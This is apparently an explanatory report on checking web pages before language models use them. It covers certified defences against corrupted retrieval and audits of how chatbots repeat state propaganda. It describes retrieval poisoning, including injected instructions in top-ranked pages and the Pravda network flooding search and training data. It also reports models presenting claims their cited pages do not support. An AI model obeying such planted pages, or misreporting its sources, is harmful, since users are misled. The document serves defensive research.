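| | Wrong answers caught using the altered passage | Wrong answers caught using the original |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (60 questions) | 35% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B (40 questions) | 68% | 90% |

Both models are small, and the second check had an unrealistic advantage because the researchers gave it the passage with the correct figure. A gatekeeper on the web would have to find such a source and recognise it as the right one. Even with the passage, the check missed 23% of Mistral's wrong answers, because it only tested whether the answer's figure appeared somewhere in the passage, so a wrong answer could pass by matching some other number.

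The same weakness appeared in the team's own question-answering system. When asked about NVIDIA's revenue, it gave figures from a sample file about another chipmaker, AMD. Its automatic check approved the answer because every number matched the notes the system had written from that file.

Results from actual fact-checking also suggest that better evidence would prevent many errors. When the program studied by Pavlíček and colleagues searched large document collections, it made 90 errors on claims for which annotators had found evidence. It had all of that evidence in only 20 of those cases. In 68 others, some of the evidence was missing from the collection or the program failed to select it, and the remaining two were technical failures. A second model judging the same search results would have lacked the same evidence in those 68 cases, though a second search might have found some of it.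 This fits with the gains that Usmanova and colleagues got from better evidence.

Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, replaced one vote on a panel of seven models with a different kind of evidence. The models judged whether computer programs were correct, and the replacement vote came from running about a fifth of the available tests on each program. The effective number of votes hardly changed, but accuracy rose by 11.2 points on the programs where the original vote was 4 to 3. Accuracy couldn't change on the other programs, because replacing one vote can't overturn a larger majority. The 4-to-3 votes made up 16% of the total, so overall accuracy rose by only 1.8 points.

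In one case, four of the seven judges rejected a correct formula for counting certain numbers, one because its own derivation was wrong. When the tests ran the program, it gave the right answers.

Replacing one majority vote with the test result whenever the vote was close raised overall accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6%. Using only the tests and ignoring the judges raised it to 87.6%. The tests had an advantage because they were drawn from the full set that Shu used to decide which programs were correct. They could miss a bug, but they could never reject a program that the full set would pass. Web pages rarely come with evidence this dependable. Still, good outside evidence can be more accurate than a panel of judges, and giving it only one vote in seven wastes much of its value.

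## Can a gatekeeper's reliability be proved?

A test measures a gatekeeper's error rate on the pages tested, while a proof could also cover untested pages, including ones an attacker hasn't written yet. Several such proofs exist, but each assumes something about the pages, and most don't concern whether the pages are true.

### A limit on every gatekeeper

A gatekeeper can separate true pages from false ones only if they differ in the evidence it has, which includes the text, what the gatekeeper learned in training and any search results. Total variation distance (TV) measures this difference. It is the largest gap that any yes-or-no test of the evidence can produce between the share of true pages that pass and the share of false pages that pass. TV is 0 if the two kinds of page look the same in the evidence and 1 if some test separates them perfectly.

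A gatekeeper is itself one of these tests. It passes a share 1 − FR of true pages, where FR is its false rejection rate, and a share FA of false pages, where FA is its false acceptance rate. The gap between the two shares can't exceed TV, so

FA + FR ≥ 1 − TV.

Suppose a gatekeeper looks for independent confirmation of each page and finds the following:

| Result of the search | True pages | False pages |
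|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | 50% | 10% |
| Nothing either way | 40% | 50% |
| Contradiction | 10% | 40% |

The "confirmed or not" test has the largest gap, so TV is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and the two error rates must add up to at least 60%. Passing only confirmed pages reaches this minimum, with 10% false acceptance and 50% false rejection. Passing the middle row as well gives a higher total, with 60% false acceptance and 10% false rejection. No rule based on this evidence can have a balanced accuracy above 70%.

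Better evidence lowers the minimum total. If a phone call settled every case in the middle row, TV would rise to 0.8 and the minimum total would fall to 20%. Someone who writes false pages can raise the minimum by making them resemble true ones. At a TV of 0, the gatekeeper can only guess, as with the two council notices that differed in a single number.

Nobody knows the TV for the web, so the bound can't certify a particular gatekeeper. Defences with proofs avoid this problem by adding an assumption, usually that most retrieved pages are honest.

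### RobustRAG and the majority vote

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which has the downstream model answer from each page separately and then combines the answers. A false page can corrupt only the answer based on it, whatever it contains.

For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a vote. Suppose f of the pages are false. They can add at most f votes to the runner-up, so the winner is safe if its lead among the honest pages is greater than f. Here is how that works with ten pages:

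| False pages | Answers from the honest pages | Lead | Is the winner safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 right | 6 | Yes |
| 5 | 5 right | 5 | No |
| 2 | 5 right, 3 wrong | 2 | No |
| 2 | 3 right, 5 with no answer | 3 | Yes |
| 3 | 3 right, 4 with no answer | 3 | No |
| 2 | 1 right, 7 outdated | 6 | Yes, but it is the outdated answer |

A vote among ten pages still produces the right answer with up to four false pages, if all the others give the right answer. If the others give different answers, two false pages can be enough to force a tie. If seven pages are false and give the same answer, that answer wins 7 to 3.

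The rows where many pages have no answer are probably the most realistic. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 19% to 31% of Google results for questions from three standard sets contained the right answer word for word. At that rate, about two or three pages in ten can count toward the right answer, and the vote tolerates only one or two false pages.

Voting doesn't work directly on open questions, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" would count as different answers. One version of RobustRAG instead extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and has the model write a final answer from the common keywords alone. A keyword must appear in at least

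min(0.2 × n, 3)

answers, where n is the number of pages that gave one. With ten answers, the minimum is two, so a word that appears in only one false page gets dropped. With five or fewer, a single page is enough to get its words through. Another version adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word when it reads each page separately. One page can add at most 1 to any word's total, which again limits its influence.

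Xiang and colleagues certify an answer from keywords by working out which keywords an attacker could add or remove, running the model on every possible combination, and keeping the worst result. If there are more than about 15 such keywords, they count the certification as failed. The table gives the ranges for the 7-billion-parameter versions of Mistral and Llama 2 on 100 questions per set. Certified accuracy is the share of questions that the system is sure to answer correctly no matter what one false page in ten says.

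| | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| News quiz, multiple choice | 78–81% | 69–71% |
| News quiz, open answers | 61–71% | 31–38% |
| Natural Questions | 53–62% | 26–36% |

The guarantee covers adaptive attacks, and actual accuracy can be higher than the guaranteed minimum. With the keyword method, Mistral answered 72% of the open news questions correctly under two real attacks, although its certified accuracy, the minimum the proof guarantees, was only 38%. When five of ten pages were false, certified accuracy fell to zero.

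These certificates can be computed only for test questions, because they require the correct answer and a set of pages known to be honest. An operator running a live search has neither, but can still use the vote. If at most f pages are false and the winning answer leads by more than f votes among all the pages, it must also be the most common answer among the honest pages, because removing f votes can't erase that lead. But the operator has to assume a value for f, and the most common answer among the honest pages may be wrong.

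### ReliabilityRAG and the largest consistent set

RobustRAG throws away most of the text, which hurts long answers. ReliabilityRAG is closer to a gatekeeper, because it selects pages and passes them on whole. It works in four steps:

1. The model answers the question from each page separately, and the system drops pages that don't contain an answer.
2. A smaller model checks every pair of answers for a contradiction.
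3. The system finds the largest set of pages with no contradictions between them. If several sets are equally large, it picks the one with the higher-ranked pages.
4. The downstream model answers from the pages in that set.

The third step is a hard computing problem in general, but 20 pages have only about a million subsets, which a computer can check in milliseconds.

Shen and colleagues prove that with a perfect contradiction checker, and fewer than half of the pages false, the selected set is exactly the set of honest pages. The proof assumes that honest pages never contradict one another and that every false page contradicts every honest one. If the honest pages split into two groups that disagree, the larger group is selected even if it is wrong. False pages that agree with one another can also form the largest set. When only three honest pages contain an answer, three false ones are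 enough for a tie, which the search ranking breaks.

A second proof allows the checker to make mistakes. If at most a fifth of the pages are false, the chance of selecting a false one shrinks exponentially as the number of pages grows. However, the proof requires a "large enough" number of pages and checker errors that are independent across pairs. Independence is doubtful, since a page that fools the checker once may well fool it again when compared with a similar answer.

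The checker also has to be very accurate. Under one version of the conditions, with ten pages, two of them false, it can wrongly report a contradiction in at most about 3% of honest pairs and miss at most about 23% of real contradictions. With 100 pages, the limit on wrong reports falls to about 0.3%. The checker in the experiments gets about 9% of a standard test wrong, and 30% of a deliberately difficult one. Those figures include other kinds of error, so they aren't directly comparable, but they give no reason to think the conditions hold in practice.

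Simulations are more useful for small searches. With a 5% error rate on honest pairs and 20% or 40% of contradictions missed, the risk of selecting a false page stayed close to zero as long as no more than about three in ten pages were false.

The system also did well in experiments. The table shows GPT-4o mini's accuracy on 500 Natural Questions with ten pages, one of which the researchers replaced.

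| | No attack | Instruction in top page | False text in top page | False text in last page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.6% | 31.2% | 58.6% | 63.6% |
| RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 58.0% | 58.8% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 64.2% | 65.8% |

ReliabilityRAG has almost no drawback when there is no attack. It helps a lot against inserted instructions and less against false text, at least on the questions tested. On TriviaQA, false text in the top page cut accuracy to 43.4% without a defence, and each of the two defences raised it to 60.4%.

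Accuracy fell further with more false pages. In a test with Mistral 7B on the news questions, the researchers rewrote the search results so that every honest page contained the answer, then corrupted four of the ten pages, all of which a perfect checker would have removed. ReliabilityRAG's accuracy was about 52%, twice RobustRAG's but well below its own score without an attack.

Favouring highly ranked pages helps only if false pages rank low. For larger searches, ReliabilityRAG draws 20 random pairs of pages, choosing higher-ranked pages more often, and compares the answers from each pair. Shen and colleagues calculate that if false pages hold 10% of the total weight, the result has about a 98% chance of being robust. In their tests with 50 pages, the top page held about 10% of the weight. But when that page contained a malicious instruction, the system selected it for 61.4% of questions,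 compared with 0.8% when the same page came last. This happened partly because many benign pages contained no answer and dropped out, which increased the false page's share of the rest.

### Proofs about representations

Other defences compare the lists of numbers that represent pages inside a model. RAGSentinel measures how each page changes the internal state of a separate model and removes pages whose effect differs from the majority's. Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove in *RAGSentinel* that this leaves only honest pages if honest pages are the majority and every false page is clearly separated from them. They add that some factually wrong pages may not be separated in this way. The proof therefore assumes the difference that the TV bound requires, and does not apply without it.

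The basic bound in *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need that separation. The method forms every possible group of n pages from the search results and looks for a tight cluster that contains more than half of the groups. *PRA-RAG* proves a limit on how far a given number of false pages can move the centre of that cluster, provided that most groups contain no false pages. Ten pages form 45 pairs. If two pages are false, 28 pairs contain no false pages, but if three are false, only 21 do, so with pairs the method tolerates two false pages.

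In one test with 20% of the pages poisoned, PRA-RAG reached 71% accuracy and gave the attacker's answer only 1% of the time. The proof is weaker than this result because it limits how much the numerical representation can change, not whether the answer changes. For example, changing 7.5 tonnes to 18 on a page about Pellow Bridge may barely move the page's representation.

### Setting a threshold with labelled examples

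Conformal prediction instead guarantees a limit on how often a system makes mistakes. Mohri and Hashimoto's *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) applies it to language model answers. Their system splits an answer into claims, scores each claim for confidence, and removes those below a threshold. A gatekeeper could do the same with the claims on a web page.

The threshold comes from examples that people have labelled. For each example, the system finds the lowest threshold at which every remaining claim is true. If a page has a true claim scored 0.9, a false one scored 0.7 and another true one scored 0.6, that threshold is just above 0.7. With n examples and an accepted error rate of α, the system sorts these thresholds from lowest to highest and uses the one in position

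(n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

With 50 examples and an α of 10%, the formula picks the 46th of the examples' lowest safe thresholds, sorted from low to high. If a new page comes from the same source as the examples, its own lowest safe threshold is equally likely to land in any of the 51 positions among theirs. The probability that it falls at or below the 46th is therefore at least 46/51, or 90.2%, and when it does, everything left on the page is true. A 99% guarantee takes at least 99 examples, because with fewer the formula points past the end of the list and the system has to remove everything.

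This guarantee covers all the remaining claims on a page together, which avoids the build-up of small errors described earlier. But meeting it can require removing many claims. Mohri and Hashimoto raised the share of GPT-4-written biographies with no false claims from roughly 30% to 80%, but had to remove about half of the claims. On Natural Questions, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of answers with no false claims by about 15 points.

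"True" here means a reference supports the claim. The two researchers labelled the claims themselves using Google, and any mistakes they made carry over into the guarantee. The guarantee also holds on average over many possible sets of examples. When they repeatedly split their 50 examples in half, setting the threshold on one half and testing on the other, the result typically varied by about 9 points.

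An empty page counts as a success, since it contains nothing false. Suppose a gatekeeper guaranteed to succeed on 90% of pages screens 1,000 and removes every claim from 600 of them. It may fail on 100 pages, and all 100 could be among the 400 that still have content. A quarter of the non-empty pages that reach the downstream model would then contain a false claim, and the guarantee would still hold.

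### When the promise lapses

The calculation depends on exchangeability, meaning the new page is as likely as any labelled page to have turned up in any position. A change in the news, the search engine or the scoring model can break this condition. In *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) used conformal prediction to select passages, and they warn that their guarantees don't hold in general because exchangeability depends on how the retriever is set up.

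The labelled pages show how ordinary false claims score, but an attacker deliberately breaks the condition by picking false claims that score well. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested something similar by replacing 10% to 50% of the true claims in model answers with plausible false ones. The share of answers with no false claims fell well below the promised level.

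Adding the same proportion of false claims to the labelled examples restored the promised level, but left many more answers empty. It also required knowing that proportion, and the guarantee still failed when the researchers underestimated it. An operator on the open web would have to keep labelling new pages without knowing whether the next attack would resemble the last one.

Some conformal guarantees cover the evidence instead of the verdict. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) describes a system that returns one set of passages that support a claim and another that contradict it. One claim was that fewer than 40,626 coronavirus cases had been confirmed by a certain date. Two versions of the same Wikipedia paragraph gave 40,625 and 40,627, and the system put one in each set.

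Jenkins and Cardei guarantee that, if the search found a genuinely supporting passage, the supporting set contains at least one with a probability of at least 1 − α. The same guarantee applies to contradicting passages. It holds even if the model that scores the passages is poor, because the threshold loosens until enough genuine passages get in. The guarantee doesn't cover the accuracy of the final verdict, which still depends on that model. When Jenkins and Cardei moved to claims from FEVER without new labelled examples, the sets fell short of the promised rate by up to 12.7 points.

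### A stable answer can be false

| | What the proof covers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | The answer to a test question stays right | The right answer leads by more than the number of false pages |
| ReliabilityRAG | No corrupted page gets selected | Few corrupted pages, honest pages that agree, an accurate checker |
| RAGSentinel | No corrupted page gets selected | An honest majority that looks different from the corrupted pages |
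| PRA-RAG | The combined representation moves only so far | Most groups of pages are clean |
| Conformal filtering | The remaining claims match a reference at a promised average rate | New pages resemble the labelled ones |
| Conformal evidence sets | The sets include genuine evidence at a promised average rate | The same, and a search that found the evidence |

The first four proofs concern stability, meaning that a few corrupted pages can't change the outcome much. In these proofs, an honest page is one the attacker didn't write or alter, even if it is outdated. RobustRAG's certified accuracy measures correctness, but only because the researchers already had the answers to the test questions. Conformal filtering comes closer to certifying truth, but only on average and only when nobody is choosing pages to defeat it. None of the six certifies that a particular live page is true when an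 attacker is active.

Stability can even preserve a false answer. Suppose ten search results all gave Pellow Bridge's weight limit as 18 tonnes before the council lowered it. As pages with the new figure replace old ones, a vote whose result four false pages can't change will also stay the same when the first four correct pages appear.

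## How do deployed assistants cope with false pages on the live web?

Commercial assistants read the live web without any such proof, and journalists, fact-checkers and researchers have tested how often the assistants repeat false claims from it. These audits test whole products, and the companies disclose little about how an assistant chooses pages or whether a separate model checks them. When an answer is wrong, outsiders usually can't tell whether the search missed the true pages, a filter passed a false one, or the model that wrote the answer accepted a claim it should have rejected.

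The results are still relevant to gatekeeping, because something between the search and the answer has to screen out false pages. An assistant repeats a false page only if every check in the product accepts the claim, so an audit's failure rate is closer to a false agreement rate (how often all the checks wrongly accept the same claim) than to the error rate of any single part. A gatekeeper inside the product could therefore be missing many more false pages than the audit shows.

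### Fifteen falsehoods spread by states

In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR published *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, which describes a test it ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote one neutral question, such as whether the event happened, and one that assumed the story was true, such as why the event happened.

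In mid-July NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six popular chatbots with web access: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. NPR collected results from four search engines, along with the AI summaries that three of them (Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo) place above the links. It then asked three things about each AI answer:

1. Did it open with a correct yes or no, or directly challenge the false premise?
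2. Did it accurately analyse the premise or its sources at any point?
3. Did it reach the right conclusion?

Three yeses counted as a debunk, three noes as a complete failure, and any mixture as muddled.

The chatbots debunked the false stories about three quarters of the time. In June, for example, Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, and Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, all the chatbots and Google's summary rejected the premise.

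Meta AI did worse on a claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which never published it. Pro-Russian sites had spread a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. A gatekeeper that relied on the reputation of the named source could easily have passed this story.

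The search engines' AI summaries also debunked most of the false stories, but less often than the chatbots did. Google's usually succeeded, Bing's usually failed, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on fewer than 15 answers.

To compare AI with ordinary search, NPR counted only complete failures. A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. This rule is lenient to search engines, since one good link among nine bad ones is enough to pass, but they still failed more often than the chatbots. The summaries failed more often than the search engines.

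The AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines linked to them, so the chatbots' advantage probably came from how they used the pages rather than from finding more reliable ones. Claude cited such sites more often in answers that failed than in answers that succeeded. The sites may have misled Claude, or there may have been few good pages on those stories.

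Google objected that many of the "failed" answers offered useful context and links, and that the questions were rare and unlike normal use. DuckDuckGo made a similar complaint. The objection about normal use is fair, because the test can't measure how often an ordinary user meets a falsehood. For a gatekeeper, though, the important figure is how often a published false claim gets through.

Google said it had updated some of the answers, and Bing no longer shows a summary for the failed questions that NPR sent to Microsoft. These fixes improve scores on known falsehoods but may not help with new ones.

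The test used only 15 stories. If the chatbots mostly failed on the same ones, the true debunking rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. Every story was false, so the test didn't measure how often chatbots reject true stories, and a chatbot that habitually denied whatever it was asked about would have done very well.

### Why NewsGuard's earlier figure looks worse

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that ten leading AI tools repeated false claims in 35% of their answers, up from 18% in August 2024. Over the same period, the tools stopped declining to answer.

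| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| False share of the answers given | 26% | 35% |

For every 31 refusals that disappeared, the tools gave 14 more debunks and 17 more answers that repeated a false claim. If a debunk does no harm, the change reduces overall harm only if a refusal does more than about 55% as much harm as a repeated falsehood.

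NewsGuard attributes the change to web search, which gave the tools information about recent events but also exposed them to unreliable pages. This explanation is plausible and fits the *Synthetic Web* results. But the models and the news also changed between the two audits, so the figures don't show how much of the change was due to search.

The tests behind the debunking rates of 65% in 2025 and about 75% in 2026 differ too much to show that debunking rose. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* describes testing each chatbot with 30 prompts, three for each of ten false claims. One is an innocent request for facts, one is a leading question, and one is written as if by a malign actor who wants to misuse the chatbot. The joint test with NPR used only the first two kinds.

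This difference alone could explain the gap. If chatbots debunked 75% of claims for the first two users and 45% for the malign one, the average would be 65%. The audits also covered different chatbots and topics. The earlier one included health and companies as well as politics and foreign affairs.

NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the harsher prompts as a test of the conditions where the stakes are highest. They are a reasonable way to test a product's safeguards, but they are less informative about gatekeeping, because a model that can identify a claim as false may still write it up for someone who asks. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem, since its *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian Infection* promotes filters for AI developers.

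### Full Fact and Forum AI

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT neutral questions about fake images and false stories. Its staff judged the answers and recorded 39 major errors in five months, though this count does not show how often errors occur. Models gave false answers both before and after the charity published its own articles on the claims.

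One earlier case is particularly awkward for gatekeepers. After a stabbing on a train in Huntingdon, England, a user asked Grok whether an image of the scene was AI-generated. According to Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews*, Grok called it a genuine photo that matched eyewitness accounts, and only later acknowledged that it was fake. The attack was real, so the fake agreed with reliable reporting about it. Checking for agreement with trustworthy sources won't catch a false detail that someone has added to a true event. (Full Fact has received funding from Google, one of the companies whose models it tests.)

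Full Fact has since begun a broader benchmark. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and marked repeated answers by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions.

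The recurring mistakes were subtler. Models presented old figures as current, or gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. Outdated documents and true but misplaced texts caused the same problems in the controlled tests. A gatekeeper would find nothing false on a page that correctly states a rule for England.

Forum AI, a startup, got much worse results from a different kind of test. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, according to *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, a Bloomberg story in The Star from May 2026. Almost 36% of the answers about elections had at least one factual error, and for Grok the figure was nearly 52%.

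Forum AI looked for any error in an answer, whereas NPR judged the gist. If only 2.6% of claims are false and errors are independent, an answer with 17 claims has a 36% chance of containing at least one false claim. Forum AI's most alarming figure, that 90% of election answers failed, also includes failures for bias or choice of sources. More than half of the election answers must have failed for those reasons alone.

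The chatbots cited state-controlled media in 35% of answers about foreign policy, but those answers didn't necessarily present the cited claims as true. In the NPR test, ChatGPT's answer included a useful warning that the reported number of signatures on a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media.

Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, which it built with advice from experts in foreign affairs and geopolitics. Using a model makes it practical to grade thousands of answers, but a model that makes the same mistakes as the chatbots will miss some of their errors. Anthropic asked to see the underlying data.

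### Where true pages are scarce

Assistants do well on recent news when reliable reports are easy to find. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 questions drawn from same-day stories on six regional BBC services. The best systems scored over 90%. The questions were multiple-choice and concerned real events, so the study tested how well assistants find true pages more than how well they resist false ones.

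Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* reports that the models' accuracy varied by language, at 79.3% for the Hindi service and between 88.9% and 91.3% for the others. The models relied heavily on English pages for every region, and the figures on those pages sometimes differed from the ones in local reports.

A data void is a topic with few reliable pages, and anyone can fill it. Lawfare, a site about law and security, gives the example of false claims that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had used stolen aid to buy a hotel and casino in Cyprus, a villa in Tuscany and a superyacht. Fringe sites repeated the names of these properties alongside the story. Several chatbots then presented the story as fact and cited Russian propaganda sites.

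In a void, even a good gatekeeper lets through many false pages because most of the pages it checks are false. If 90% of the pages on a topic are false, almost 49% of the pages that the gatekeeper in the first section's example passes are false, compared with 0.55% when only 5% of the pages on the topic are false. Methods that look for agreement do even worse, because the false pages are the majority.

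The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites, is the best-known attempt to fill such gaps. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024 (Meduza, 2025, *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots*). When NewsGuard tested chatbots on the network's false stories, 56 of 450 answers (12%) linked directly to the network's articles (Price, 2025, *Russian Disinformation Floods AI Chatbots, Study Finds*).

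Articles from the Pravda network could reach an assistant through search or through training data. The second route is harder to demonstrate. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that AI developers use for training. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

DFRLab predicts that this will skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. Forty thousand pages are fewer than one in 25,000 of the archive, but they could matter on a subject that few other pages mention.

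The evidence about Chinese state media is stronger. CSMaP's *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* reports 3.1 million matching documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset. They made up 1.64% of its Chinese-language documents and a much larger share of those on politically sensitive topics. Models also gave more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English. A gatekeeper that checks pages from memory could have the same slant, and the English-only NPR test wouldn't have revealed it.

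NPR also cites a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools are more often inaccurate when questionable sources are common and reliable ones rare. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* measured how a published correction might affect this. Its researchers collected 2,268 answers from four models about 63 fabrications from influence operations. The models rejected 81% of the fabrications, repeated 3%, and left the reader unsure in the other 16%.

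The models rejected 93% of the fabrications that a certified fact-checker had debunked and 76% of the others. They tended to repeat the wording of published corrections that were available when they were trained. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of fact-checks, since fact-checkers probably choose prominent stories, which journalists also write about. Still, the result agrees with *MISLEADQA*, where adding a text with the right answer also protected models.

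### Claims that the cited pages don't support

An assistant can also choose a reliable page and misreport what it says. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) entered 55,393 trending queries into Google over 40 days in March and April. Google showed an AI Overview, its summary above the links, for 7,583 of them. A Grok model split these summaries into 98,020 claims and compared each with the text of the cited pages.

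It found that 11.0% of the claims lacked proper support. Most of these (7.0% of all claims) didn't appear in any cited text that the team had collected. Another 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and for 1.4% the cited pages disagreed with each other. For example, according to one summary, the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but according to a cited page, it loops around the Moon without entering orbit.

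The 7.0% may be too high because the team left out social media pages, which could contain some of the missing support. YouTube, Facebook and Instagram alone accounted for almost 13% of Google's citations. Google told NPR that summaries can draw on several pages and on related searches. However, a summary that faithfully repeats a false page passes this check. About half of the queries were about sport, and the rate may differ for questions about medicine or law.

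On a scale from 0 to 1 based on expert site ratings, the cited sites averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the other links on the first page. But Xu and colleagues found that source quality and faithfulness to the sources were largely independent, as they were in *Verified Misguidance*. A gatekeeper that approves pages before the downstream model reads them can't prevent that model from misreporting them.

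Citations also leave many statements uncovered. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined AI Overviews on medical questions and could score only 12,175 of 24,060 statements against a cited page. In one case, the summary included advice to keep a child awake, which was not on any of the cited pages.

The study used a small model, HallOumi, to judge whether statements were supported. In 16 of its 19 disagreements with human coders, HallOumi rejected a statement that the humans considered supported. Used as a gatekeeper, it would have blocked those statements.

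### Model-written fact-checks on X

People already use models as public fact-checkers. Between February and September 2025, users of the social network X made 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity, according to *@Grok Is This True?*. X also lets AI programs write Community Notes, short corrections that users propose and rate. A note becomes public only if people who usually disagree with one another agree that it is helpful.

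Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran such a program from November 2025 to January 2026. X supplied posts that users had flagged as possibly misleading. Grok-4-fast searched the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether to write a note and, if so, wrote it. GPT-5-mini declined to write one for 29.0% of posts because people were unlikely to find them misleading, and for another 6.9% because the evidence was insufficient.

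The program published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. A rating of "helpful" counted as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The estimated advantage of the model's notes was

0.104 − 0.087x − 0.190x²,

where x is the rater's political position, negative for left and positive for right. A centrist rater (x = 0) scored the model's notes about 0.10 higher than human ones. The advantage was about the same at x = −0.5 but only 0.01 at x = 0.5.

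| | Model's notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Raters tagged "good sources" | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Raters tagged "incorrect" | 24.0% | 22.6% |
| Raters tagged "note not needed" | 36.6% | 25.7% |
| Factual reporting of cited sites, from 0 to 5 | 3.48 | 3.21 |
| Notes that became public | 13.1% | 18.0% |

Only raters who found a note at least somewhat helpful could choose the first tag, and only those who found it less than fully helpful could choose the next two. The scores for cited sites come from Media Bias/Fact Check, which covered 58% of the model's links and 38% of the human writers' links. The human writers cited posts on X far more often than the model did, while the model cited news agencies and broadcasters more often.

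Fewer of the model's notes than human notes became public, partly because the model could write only after enough users had flagged a post. Late notes collect fewer ratings, and X's formula penalises notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the model's notes scored slightly higher than the human ones (0.21 against 0.18). The difference in how many would have become public was small enough to be due to chance.

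The "incorrect" row is probably the most relevant to a gatekeeper, and the difference there could also be due to chance. Raters preferred the model's sources and neutral tone, but they didn't find its notes more accurate than people's. The study had no separate check of whether the notes were true, and raters on both political sides can like a note that is wrong.

The model's biggest advantages were on health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative pages are plentiful. It had little or no advantage on AI-generated content. It also tended to take jokes and opinions literally, which explains many of the "not needed" tags. Users had already picked out these posts as suspicious, whereas a gatekeeper has to decide which of the thousands of ordinary sentences it reads need checking.
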